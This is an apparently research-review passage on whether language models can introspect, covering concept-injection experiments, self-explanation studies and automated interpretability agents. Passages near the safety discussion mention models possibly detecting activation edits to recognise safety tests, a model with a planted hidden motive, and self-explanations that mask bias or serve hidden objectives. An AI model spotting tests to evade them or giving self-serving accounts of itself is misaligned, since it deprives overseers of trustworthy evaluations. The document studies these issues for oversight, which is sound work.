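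Song and colleagues prefer a practical test, under which a process counts as introspection only if it gives the model more reliable information about its internal states than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation. Philosophers call this advantage privileged access. The temperature reports clearly fail the test, since another model can read the same sentence.

### How concept injection works

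To test for grounding, researchers need to change a model's internal state without changing the text. Lindsey did this with concept injection, which takes four steps.

Researchers first find the activation pattern for a concept such as "bread". They give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record its activation at one layer, just before it answers. They do the same for many other words, average the results and subtract:

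**v** = **a**(bread) − average of **a**(other words)

Subtracting removes whatever all these prompts have in common, such as being a request for information. The researchers then start a new conversation, in which they tell the model that they may inject a "thought" into its network. As the model reads the question and answers it, they add the pattern to its activations at the chosen layer:

**h**′ = **h** + α**v**

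Here **h** is the model's normal activation, **h**′ is the altered one, and α is the strength of the injection. For example, suppose an activation had two numbers instead of thousands, and that the activation for "bread" were (5, 2) and the average for other words were (1, 2). Then **v** would be (4, 0), and an injection at strength 2 would turn an activation of (3, 7) into (11, 7).

Finally, the researchers ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. They also ask the same question without injecting anything. The prompt is identical in both cases, so if the model says "yes" far more often after an injection, the difference must come from its activations.

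### What Lindsey found

In one example, Anthropic's researchers injected the pattern for text in capital letters into Claude Opus 4.1. The model immediately reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. It had not yet written anything from which it could have inferred this.

Most attempts fail. Lindsey tested nine Claude models on 50 randomly chosen words and counted a success only if the model claimed to detect a thought, named it correctly, made the claim before mentioning the word, and wrote coherently. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. None of the publicly released models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. (A model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 trials without one.)

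Opus 4.1 detected injected concepts best when researchers injected them about two thirds of the way through the model. When they injected a concept later than that, the model sometimes reported it only after using the word. With "amphitheaters", it said it detected nothing, described its state as feeling like its "typical amphitheaters", and then corrected itself. Weak injections usually go undetected, while very strong ones take over the answer. For example, a model injected with "dust" describes a speck of dust instead of reporting a thought about dust. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns like "justice" and "betrayal". It rarely detected random patterns, even at high strength (9 of 100 trials).

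Lindsey also tested simpler explanations. An injection might make a model more inclined to say "yes", but the same injections didn't make Opus 4.1 say "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no". Or the model might claim to detect a thought so that it could talk about bread. To test this, Lindsey told it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, which let it talk about bread without claiming to detect a thought. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. But it needed to know what to look for. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it gave answers that suggested introspection in just 2 of 50 trials.

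Another experiment asked a model about its intentions rather than about injections. The researchers showed the model a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and wrote an unrelated answer for it, such as "bread". When they asked whether it had meant to say that, it normally replied that the answer was an accident. If they had injected "bread" while it read the sentence, it more often said it had meant the word. Injecting "bread" after the answer had no similar effect, so the model must have been using its earlier activations to judge what it had intended. It was still wrong, since it had never chosen the word, and it made up reasons for having thought of bread. A self-report can evidently depend partly on a real internal state and still include made-up details.

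### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injected-thought test on two large open models, using 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported between 3.6% and 53.9% of injections, and Llama 3.1 405B between 4.3% and 31.7%, counting only coherent answers. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, though the researchers ran only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

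The models were much worse at naming the concept. Qwen's accuracy never exceeded 13.9% at any layer, and 74.8% of its wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The models seem to detect that something is unusual and then fall back on a common, concrete word. If they could partly identify the injected concept, their wrong guesses should be related to it, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models' correct answers occur because the injection itself makes them more likely to say the word.

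The test was also very sensitive to wording. At many layers, Qwen with an injected thought was as likely to report that *another* model had received a thought as to report that it had received one itself. Even at one of the layers where this didn't happen, it reported feeling that it had hands in 29% of trials, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than that, so some of the effect remains, but it is smaller than the original question alone would suggest.

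### Where the ability comes from

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for the mechanism. They compared three versions of Gemma3-27B, an open Google model. The base version had been trained only to predict text. The instruction-tuned version had been trained further to act as a helpful assistant. To make the refusal-ablated version, researchers took the instruction-tuned model and removed the direction in its activations associated with refusing requests.

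The base version reported a thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42.3% of trials without one, so its answers did not indicate whether a thought had been injected. At a fairly low strength, the instruction-tuned version reported 10.8% of injections and gave no false alarms. The refusal-ablated version reported 63.8%, with 7.3% false alarms, and its rate of both detecting a thought and naming it correctly rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. Macar and colleagues think assistants learn to deny having thoughts, and that this habit suppresses correct reports along with false ones.

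They then used OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers publish versions from each stage of training. After the model had learned to imitate good answers, it still couldn't tell whether there had been an injection. It could after the next stage, called direct preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. Pairs from any one subject area were enough to produce some of the effect, so the training didn't have to be about introspection.

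Macar and colleagues found features in Gemma that they call gates, which push the model towards answering "no" and are most active when nothing has been injected. Hundreds of thousands of other features, called evidence carriers, respond to injections in particular directions and suppress the gates. If the evidence carriers suppress the gates enough, the model can answer "yes". To test this, the researchers reset the gates to their normal values during injections, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from injected trials into ordinary ones, the model reported a thought in up to 25.1% of them, although none had been injected.

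Naming the concept relies largely on other parts of the model. When the researchers supplied the beginning of the answer ("Yes, I detect..."), resetting the gates only reduced correct naming from 57.7% to 46.2%. This fits what Lederman and Mahowald saw in models' behavior. The mechanism uses many detectors that mostly signal that something is unusual and reveal little about what the model is thinking.

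A model can also answer "no" by default even when it has detected something. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during one exchange and stopped the injection before asking about it, so the model had to rely on stored activations. The average probability of "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model might detect injected concepts, the figures rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. After an injection, the signal for "yes" was strong in the middle layers but faded in the last few.

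However, something other than the explanatory document's content may have helped. When the question was vaguer, meaningless text of the same length worked better than the document. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

### Does it improve with capability?

Lindsey's best results came from the two most capable models he tested, which suggests that introspection improves as models become more capable. But among the other seven, the more capable models didn't consistently do better, and the models he tested differed in training as well as capability. Opus 4.1 is more than a year old, so these results don't show how well the strongest current models would do.

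Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, compared models of different sizes within two families. They injected a concept into one of several numbered sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. Yes-or-no questions were useless for Llama-3.1-8B, because injections made it more inclined to agree that it had detected a thought, but just as inclined to agree that the Moon is made of green cheese. A general leaning towards "yes" doesn't help a model pick the right sentence.

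With five sentences, where chance is 20%, the Llama model with 1 billion parameters did no better than chance at its best layer and strength. The 3-billion model got about 65% right, and the 8-billion model about 88%. In a ten-sentence version, where chance is 10%, their scores averaged over all layers and strengths were only 9.6%, 14.4% and 16.8%. So the larger models can do very well, but only under a narrow range of conditions.

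Training also mattered more than size. After the same kind of training on examples of the task, the smallest model averaged 60.6% and the largest averaged 28.3%. There is decent evidence that very small models lack this ability and somewhat larger ones have it, but the evidence that it keeps improving through to frontier models is weak because it depends mostly on two Claude models.

### The sceptical case

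In *Can LLMs Introspect?: A Reality Check* (May 2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue that researchers have claimed too much. They say a good test must require privileged access, so that nobody could pass it using the input alone. It must also require second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own representations. This second requirement is close to Lindsey's condition of metacognitive representation.

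One popular kind of test does not show that models have privileged access to their own internal states. Researchers record a model's activations as it reads sentences about, say, being kind or unkind to a baby, and use the activations to sort the sentences into two groups. They then show the model some sentences with their group labels and ask it to label new ones. Models can do this, which earlier studies took as a sign of introspection. But Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers given only the input words did as well or better. When they based the labels on an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have got by always choosing the more common label.

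Detecting an injected concept does require privileged access, because the text stays the same. But Singh and colleagues object that a model could pass the test by detecting oddness of any kind, since "something is odd here" is true in exactly the same trials as "someone altered my activations." They added trials in which they altered nothing inside the model but began the prompt by telling it that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed the ordinary test, often reported these trials as injections. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably distinguish the two kinds of interference.

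Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models from Lindsey's study. They also accept that a model could pass their version of the test without any second-order computation. They give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation is unusually large. The rule could be very accurate, but few people would call it introspection.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, reply that detecting an anomaly can be introspection if the report depends on the internal change and doesn't simply translate it into words. They asked three small models which of ten positions, if any, contained an injected concept. The models chose the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, against a chance rate of 10%, although the concepts were ones the researchers had selected because the models were good at locating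 them. Injecting random patterns of the same size didn't work, so the models can't have been simply looking for unusually large activations.

Zou and colleagues traced the answers to two groups of attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between tokens. Gate heads influence whether the model reports a position, and router heads help select which one. When the researchers made the router heads attend to the wrong position, the models most often reported that position. This shows in some detail how an internal change becomes a report. Whether the model represents its own state or merely responds to it depends partly on what "represents" means, so more accurate scores won't settle the question.

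A later result casts doubt on location tests. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected patterns into one of nine sentences and trained a linear probe to identify which one. In an untrained OLMo model with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. Early in training, the probe reached 98.3% while the model's own answers were still no better than chance. By the end of its basic training, the model answered correctly 89.6% of the time, but only 37.7% if the injection came six layers later.

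So an injection leaves a trace that is easy to find, and a model can learn to report the injection's location without any general ability to inspect itself. The probe also did better than the model, at 99.1%, and needed little computation. This result might therefore not count as introspection under Song and colleagues' definition, although the probe, unlike the model, needed labelled examples.

### Which results survive

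The temperature reports don't show that a model can detect what is happening inside itself, because an outsider can also estimate the temperature from the text. The tests in which a model labels sentences by its own activations have the same problem, since an outsider can label the sentences by reading them. Yes-or-no answers from small models aren't good evidence either, unless researchers also check how the models answer unrelated questions.

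Lindsey's result for Opus 4 and 4.1 is still evidence that a model can report an internal change that nothing in the prompt reveals. Macar and colleagues strengthen that evidence considerably by finding a mechanism and changing the model's answers through it. They also show that the mechanism isn't a single direction that means "yes". For some pairs of concepts, a model reported a thought both when they injected the difference between the two and when they injected its exact opposite. A single direction could explain at most one of these reports. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment holds up against the objection that the model is reacting to an injection still under way, and the location tests hold up against the objection about "yes". None of this work establishes metacognitive representation, and Lindsey doesn't claim that his does.

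All these experiments use artificial changes that never occur in normal use, so their results may not apply to states that arise naturally, where the evidence is less encouraging. *Don't Ask*, a March 2026 study of numeric self-reports, found that models' ratings of their own states shift when researchers alter the relevant activations, but aren't specific enough to measure any one state. Training a model to report on itself can help, but Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* that with ordinary training examples, the model may learn to rely on signals that merely accompany the state it should report.

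Even a crude ability to detect changes to its own activations could affect how a model behaves in safety tests. Researchers sometimes alter a model's activations to stop it from recognising a test, as Anthropic did when it removed words like "fake" in the blackmail experiment. A model that detects the alteration may have another reason to suspect a test. Asking the model whether it noticed a change isn't a reliable way to rule this out, since Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' model almost always answered "no" until they changed the prompt.

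## Does a model explain itself better than others can explain it?

Models can learn to explain themselves somewhat better than unrelated models can explain them. But a closely related model can explain a model about as well as it explains itself, so the advantage may come mostly from a shared internal format rather than from self-knowledge. The main studies also don't compare a model's account of itself with what its developers could find out, the comparison that matters most to anyone hoping that models will take over explaining.

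### The argument that models will out-explain their makers

People struggle to understand a model by taking it apart, and its written reasoning is becoming less informative, so it is tempting to let the model do the explaining. The argument that models will eventually do this better than their makers goes like this:

1. A model already computes in its own representations, so it doesn't have to discover them.
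2. Training can tie those representations to words.
3. The tie improves as models become more capable.
4. Outside methods of explaining a model improve more slowly.
5. Therefore, models will come to explain their own internals better than their makers do.

Belinda Li comes close to making this argument in *Introspective Interpretability* (2026). She imagines a model that diagnoses a patient with acid reflux. The user would ask the model what led to the diagnosis instead of calling in a specialist with interpretability tools, and the model's training would make its answer reliable. She argues that a model has direct access to everything it computes, while an outside explainer has only what researchers pass on to it, such as some of the activations. The explainer may also have to learn to approximate mechanisms the model already has.

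But she thinks introspection will probably never fully explain a model, and she expects researchers to keep using conventional tools to supply training examples and check the results.

In his 2025 study of injected concepts, Lindsey suggested that if models became good at explaining themselves, the most important job of interpretability might shift from dissecting models to building "lie detectors" for what they report about themselves. This shift hasn't happened yet. In December 2026, Lindsey's update on his team's priorities still emphasised inspecting activations directly, to catch misbehaviour that models don't put into words.

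The argument depends on the privileged access hypothesis, which holds that a model can report things about itself that an outside observer of its behaviour can't learn as well. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) restated this as a testable claim that models trained to explain their own internal computations do so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. Belinda Li, the study's lead author, adds in her essay that a fair comparison requires giving both explainers the same resources and letting the outsider see the first model's inputs and outputs.

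Both versions compare a model with other models, not with the people who built it, so the hypothesis could be true even if the argument's conclusion is false.

### Having a computation and being able to describe it

A model can't necessarily describe its own representations, even though it computes in them almost by definition. Singh and colleagues give the example of a model that uses its internal representation of sentiment to judge whether a film review is positive. Nobody would say that the model is inspecting that representation. People are in a similar position. Singh and colleagues cite psychological research, going back to the 1970s, in which people confidently made up explanations for their own behaviour.

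Some older AI systems could accurately report what they had done. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, applied explicit rules, and Barez and colleagues point out that such a program can display the rule it used. Language models have no such rules, and Lindsey notes that they can incorrectly describe even the methods they use to do calculations.

So most of the work falls to the premise that training can tie a model's representations to words.

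### Predicting one's own behaviour

The idea of testing this by comparing a model with an outsider goes back to *Looking Inward: Language Models Can Learn About Themselves by Introspection*, by Binder, Chua and colleagues. They trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and compared each with another model given the same information about that behaviour. According to Singh and colleagues' summary, the model predicted itself better than the outsider did.

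But a model can answer such a question without using any information about how it works. If asked whether it would accept a risky bet, it can work out its response to the bet internally and report that, much as a person can find out whether they would laugh at a joke by imagining hearing it. Binder and colleagues acknowledged that their results were consistent with this. The outsider can't do the same, because it would work out its own response instead. The model therefore has a real form of privileged access, but only to what it would do, not to how it arrives there, so this does little to close the understanding gap. Lindsey prefers to call it self-modelling and to reserve "introspection" for access to internal states.

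Plunkett and colleagues came a little closer to testing whether models can report how they make decisions. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using randomly generated weights, which set how much each attribute of an option counted. According to Lindsey, the models could then report those weights fairly accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and further training improved the reports. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have guessed them from general knowledge. However, Singh and colleagues note that the reports may have come from stored facts about the model's habits rather than from observing its decisions as it made them.

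### Training a model to describe its own internals

Li and colleagues went further inside. They chose three kinds of question that existing methods can answer, and trained models to give the answers directly:

- **Feature descriptions:** what kind of text activates a given feature?
- **Activation patching:** if researchers replaced one of the model's activations with an activation from another prompt, would its answer change, and to what?
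- **Input ablation:** if they removed part of the prompt, would the answer change, and to what?

The target model for the feature descriptions was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Sparse autoencoders had already found about 131,000 features in each layer, and the public website Neuronpedia had labels for them. The researchers inserted a feature's direction into the explainer's input as if it were a word, asked the explainer what activates the feature, and trained it to produce the label. They tested it on 1,550 features that it hadn't trained on. Although it had trained only on features, they also tested it on whole activations and on the differences between pairs of activations.

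They scored the descriptions in two ways. An AI judge compared them with the existing labels. Separately, another model used each description to predict where in a text the feature would be active, and the researchers correlated these predictions with the real activations. The table gives both scores out of 100.

| Explainer | Match with label | Prediction: new features | Prediction: whole activations | Prediction: differences |
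|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (copy of the target) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned first | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Lookup of the most similar feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
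| Untrained copy of the target | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

The copy of the target did better than Qwen3-8B on every measure. It also did much better than Llama-3.1-70B, a model almost nine times its size, at describing whole activations. Training clearly helped, since the untrained copy matched the labels far less well even when scored on the best of five attempts.

The lookup is a simple baseline that gives a new feature the label of the most similar feature in the training data. After training on 0.8% of the features (1,024 per layer), the copy of the target reached 71% to 89% of its final scores. That is about 54 for matching labels, slightly below the lookup's 58.5 with all the data, and 36, 44 and 26 on the prediction scores, all above the lookup's. Li and colleagues therefore describe self-explanation as roughly a hundred times more data-efficient than the lookup. With the same small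 sample, Qwen3-8B reached only about 25 for matching labels.

For the other two kinds of question, the target was Qwen3-8B, and the explainers were a copy of it and Llama-3.1-8B. A patching question might use the prompt "Paris is the capital of", with an activation swapped in from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the target's answer would change from France and, if so, what the new answer would be. The copy of Qwen got both parts right 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama and 5.0% for Qwen without the training.

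For input ablation, the researchers added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and asked how the answer would change without it. The copy of Qwen got 83.4% right and Llama 58.1%. Untrained Qwen got 8.9%, partly because it rarely predicted that removing the hint would change the answer.

The copy's advantage over Llama is much larger on these hint questions than on the patching questions, probably because Llama has less information. In the patching experiment, both explainers receive numbers from inside the target. Here they get only the text, so Llama has to guess how another model would answer, while the copy of Qwen can work out its own answer. Binder and colleagues tested something similar, and their result has the same simple explanation.

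The training has limits too. Li and colleagues trained a separate explainer for each kind of question, so their results don't show that a model trained to describe features could also answer a new kind of question. In early experiments, explainers also struggled to describe features from parts of the target outside the main stream of activations that runs from layer to layer. Strictly speaking, no model in the study explains itself, because the target stays fixed while a copy learns to explain it. Training a model to explain itself would change the model, and could make the explanations it had just learned outdated.

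### Why a close relative does just as well

Llama-3-8B, an earlier model than the target with different weights, described the target's features about as well as the target's own copy did, and the differences are within the margin of error. If the copy's advantage came from self-knowledge, Llama-3-8B shouldn't have had the same advantage.

The more likely reason is that the copy already uses the same format as the target. A feature is a list of numbers, and the same list can mean different things in different models. A copy of the target can read the list as it is, and a model with similar activations can read it too. Qwen3-8B must learn to convert the list before it can learn what the list means.

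Li and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-70B, using a converter that turns the target's activations into the larger model's format. When the converter started out random, the larger model did badly. When they first trained the converter to make the two models' activations resemble each other on ordinary text, the score for whole activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8. This training taught the larger model nothing more about what the activations meant, so much of its handicap must have come from the difference in format.

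Lindsey draws a similar conclusion from earlier work on models' predictions about themselves. He thinks models do model themselves better than they model others because each has privileged access to its own learned abstractions, but he doesn't think this shows explicit awareness of their own processing. He also discusses a study that compared models with others similar in behaviour or design. It found no advantage for the same model beyond what one would expect because a model is most similar to itself.

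This is a strong objection to treating the results as evidence of self-knowledge, but a much weaker one to using the method. An explainer that needs 1,024 labelled explanations per layer instead of 131,000 saves a lot of work, and a developer can always start the explainer from a copy of its own model. Many tools, including Natural Language Autoencoders, already work this way, and Barez and colleagues report that explainers usually work better when they start from a copy of the target than from another model.

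### Do a model's ordinary explanations help people predict it?

Most users will ask a model why it gave an answer, not about the direction of a feature, and the model will reply without special training in explaining itself. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how useful these replies are. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

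Suppose a model's answer is that a patient probably has heart disease, and its explanation is that the patient's age was important. Researchers give a second model, the predictor, the question and the answer, and have it predict the first model's answer for a patient who is younger but otherwise the same. The predictor makes one prediction with the explanation and one without. The researchers then ask the first model about the younger patient and check both predictions.

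They call their score normalised simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor gets 700 of 1,000 cases right without explanations and 800 with them (the numbers are invented), then

NSG = (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.33

With the explanations, the predictor makes a third fewer mistakes. Dividing by the share of mistakes it made without them makes the score fairer to models that are easy to predict, because if the predictor had started at 95%, even perfect explanations could have added only 5 points. An NSG of 1 means the explanations allow perfect prediction, 0 means they don't help, and a negative score means they make its predictions worse.

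Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The two cases in each pair differed in at most two details. The cases came from seven real datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations helped on average, with scores from 11.0% to 36.5%. No model could have scored 100%, because models don't always answer the same question in the same way. One Qwen model scored 35.6%, and the highest score it could have got was about 78%.

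To test whether any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whoever wrote it, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations still helped more in all five families. The difference was largest for GPT-5 (35.9% against 31.7%) and smallest for Gemma 3 (35.0% against 33.2%).

This is good evidence of an advantage, but a small one. In the invented example, where the predictor started with 300 mistakes, it would mean correcting 5 to 13 more of them. Explanations that another model wrote from only the question and the answer gave about nine tenths of the benefit. Self-explanations therefore seem to be useful mostly because of general good sense about the case, which another capable model also has.

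Part of the remaining advantage may come from written reasoning. Most of the models could consult their own chain of thought when they explained an answer, and the outsiders couldn't. But the Gemma models don't reason in this way and still had an advantage, so written reasoning can't explain all of it. Mayne and colleagues used only outsiders from other model families. Comparing each model with its close relatives, as Li and colleagues did, would have been useful, because a relative that weighs age and blood pressure in the same way might have written equally good explanations.

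Averages also hide some bad explanations. For the models whose rates Mayne and colleagues list, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

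That example, which looks like a bias hidden behind a principle, doesn't seem typical. When models were asked whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, their explanations were more likely to mislead when the person's education or occupation changed, but not when their race, sex or age did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble putting their criteria into words. They add that the models had no clear reason to hide anything in these tests, so the results may not apply to a model that has one.

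### Does the advantage grow with capability?

The argument depends on self-explanation improving as models become more capable, and the evidence for that is mixed. In tests by Mayne and colleagues, explanations improved with every increase in size across six Qwen 3 models, and tended to improve with size in the Gemma 3 family. Proprietary models showed no clear trend. Gemini 3 Pro gave badly misleading explanations slightly more often than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash (7.8% against 5.8%). Mayne and colleagues suggest that very weak models explain themselves badly, but that size matters little beyond a modest level of capability. Among earlier studies of the same question, one found improvement, one found mixed results and one found a decline.

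Training may matter more than size. Mayne and colleagues found signs that explanations become more faithful in the later stages of training. Belinda Li thinks ordinary training could produce some kinds of introspection, but she doubts that these include locating the circuit responsible for an answer, one of the things developers would most like to know.

Li and colleagues leave open how the advantage changes with the capability of the explainer or the complexity of the target. A larger model may be better at describing itself, but it also has more to explain. The understanding gap would narrow only if the model's explanations improved faster than its internals grew more complicated, and a score on a fixed set of questions can't show whether that is happening.

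### Do outside methods improve more slowly?

Outside methods may be falling behind. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models, and reading a model's reasoning is getting less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Tools that read activations haven't always made up for this. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which AI agents tried to predict how a model would behave if its situation were different. Agents with tools such as activation oracles did no better than agents with only the transcripts.

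But outside methods have also improved in ways that few people expected. The best example is Goodfire's recent work on neurons. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that Goodfire could remove the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model while increasing the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. That leaves far fewer activations to explain. Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether this also holds for those companies' unpublished designs.

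A deeper problem with comparing self-explanation and outside methods is that the two can overlap. If a model's advantage in explaining itself comes from its internal format, developers can use that advantage too, by building their tools from copies of the model. Every improvement in self-explanation then also improves outside methods. Barez and colleagues generally count an explainer built from a copy as a separate model, but admit that the distinction can be blurry. The same tool could therefore be cited as evidence that models are pulling ahead of their developers, if it counts as self-explanation, or that developers are keeping up, if it counts as an outside method.

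### Competing with the people who built it

To show that a model explains itself better than its developers can, researchers would have to compare its explanations with those of people who have full access to its weights, activations and training data, and good tools for studying them. Li et al. and Mayne et al. compared models only with other models and simple baselines. The evidence that Barez et al. review for and against privileged access doesn't include such a comparison either.

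The experiments by Li and colleagues couldn't have shown, on most of their measures, that a model explains itself better than outside methods can, because those methods supplied the correct answers. For example, a researcher can find out whether a hint changed Qwen's answer by deleting the hint and running Qwen again. The trained explainer gets this wrong about one time in six. It may be more convenient than the method it learned from, but it can't be more accurate when that method supplies the correct answers.

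Their prediction score is an exception, since it compares descriptions with the target's real activations. On new features, descriptions by the target's copy scored 45.1, slightly better than the 43.3 scored by existing labels of the kind it had trained on. Li and colleagues attribute this to errors in the labels. A model can therefore learn from imperfect explanations and improve on them. But the labels came from an automatic process, not from researchers studying each feature carefully. Llama-3-8B and the aligned Llama-3.1-70B also beat the labels, so the improvement didn't depend on a model explaining itself.

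A fairer contest would use a model in which researchers had planted something, such as the hidden motive in one version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model would explain its own behaviour, and a separate team would investigate it with every tool available and a similar budget. Judges would score both accounts by how well they predicted the effects of new interventions. The team would have large advantages, since it could search the training data and run experiments on the model. OpenAI traced its models' frequent mentions of goblins to a reward in training, which a model might not be able to discover however well it examined its own activations.

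Even if a model explained itself better than others could in a test, the test would cover only questions with known answers. Barez and colleagues think self-reports are most useful for suggesting hypotheses and for deciding quickly what to investigate. They warn that a model's self-report can't establish that it has no hidden objectives, and a model that did have one might give a self-serving explanation. Developers would most like to ask models about hidden objectives, but they have no known answers to check the replies against.

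## Can AI systems do the interpreting, and who checks them?

AI systems already do much of the interpreting. They label hundreds of thousands of features and can investigate a model on their own, though they are better at suggesting explanations than at testing them. People can check this work in several ways without redoing it. But these checks find common mistakes far more easily than rare ones, and the mistakes that matter most for safety may be rare.

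### Explain, simulate, compare

Automated interpretability is the use of AI systems to produce and test explanations of a model's internals. The standard method comes from an OpenAI study, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 explained the neurons of GPT-2 XL, then predicted their activations from the explanations alone. The researchers scored each explanation by comparing these predictions with the neuron's real activations, as The Decoder reported.

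The score is based on correlation. Suppose a neuron's real activations on "She flew to Houston yesterday" are 0, 0, 0, 8 and 2 (the numbers are invented). The explanation "Texan cities" leads to predictions of 0, 0, 0, 10 and 0. If *r* stands for the real activations, *p* for the predictions and a bar for an average, then

score = Σ(r − r̄)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(r − r̄)² × Σ(p − p̄)²) = 60 / √(48 × 80) = 0.97

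Predicting 10 instead of 8 lowers the score only slightly, because correlation measures how closely the predictions rise and fall with the actual values, not whether they are the same size. The explanation "words about time" would lead to predictions of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, and would score exactly 0.

According to OpenAI's summary of the study, more than 1,000 neurons got explanations that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and people still wrote better ones than GPT-4. More capable explainer models scored higher on average. But the method worked less well on larger target models, so better explainer models don't guarantee that automated labelling will keep up as target models grow.

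Even a high score shows only that an explanation predicts when a neuron is active, not what the neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that responds to full stops. It might make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help count sentences, and the explanation "full stops" would score equally well in both cases. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* put the GPT-4 explanations through two harder tests. The first checked whether a neuron responds to all the texts about its supposed concept and to no others. The second checked whether the neuron affects how the model uses that concept. Even the explanations in which GPT-4 had most confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no such effect.

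### Agents that run their own experiments

A researcher who doubted the label "full stops" would think of other explanations and design an experiment to tell them apart. AI agents can now do this too. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) proposes competing explanations of a feature and writes prompts to test them. Its explanations were better than labels written in one go.

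Companies already sell such agents. Goodfire's Silico costs $1,000 a month, which pays for five to ten autonomous experiments a week, according to *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam. He wants users to feel like a professor in charge of a hundred graduate students. Balsam is describing his own company's product, but independent researchers have measured how well agents do this kind of work.

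*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 84 circuits from small models trained to follow known programs, such as one that calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The agents had to assign each of the 163 components one of five roles, describe what the component does, and work out the task of the whole circuit. The highest scores were 79% for roles and 83% for tasks. But 72 of the components have the same role, so an agent that always gave that answer would get 44% of the roles right. The written descriptions, which are closer to what a developer needs, scored at most 0.59 out of 1.

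The stronger agents usually formed hypotheses that fit their observations. They more often went wrong later, when they planned an incomplete test or wrote code that failed. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code worked, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in more recent models. The researchers gave ten agents 20 concepts, such as Portuguese, and asked them to find the feature that best matched each one in a dictionary of 131,072 features. The agents could write their own test texts, including misleading ones like an English article about Portuguese. One score measured how well the chosen feature separated texts with the concept from texts without it, where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. The best agent's features scored 92.9, and features chosen by experts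 scored 98.9.

For another score, the researchers amplified the feature, and an AI judge rated from 0 to 4 how strongly the model's text expressed the concept. The score was the improvement over both the normal model and a random push, as a percentage of 4. The best agent scored 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts' features. The researchers chose the strength of the push differently for the two groups, which may account for some of the gap. But they also found that agents often misread their own measurements, which changing the push would not fix.

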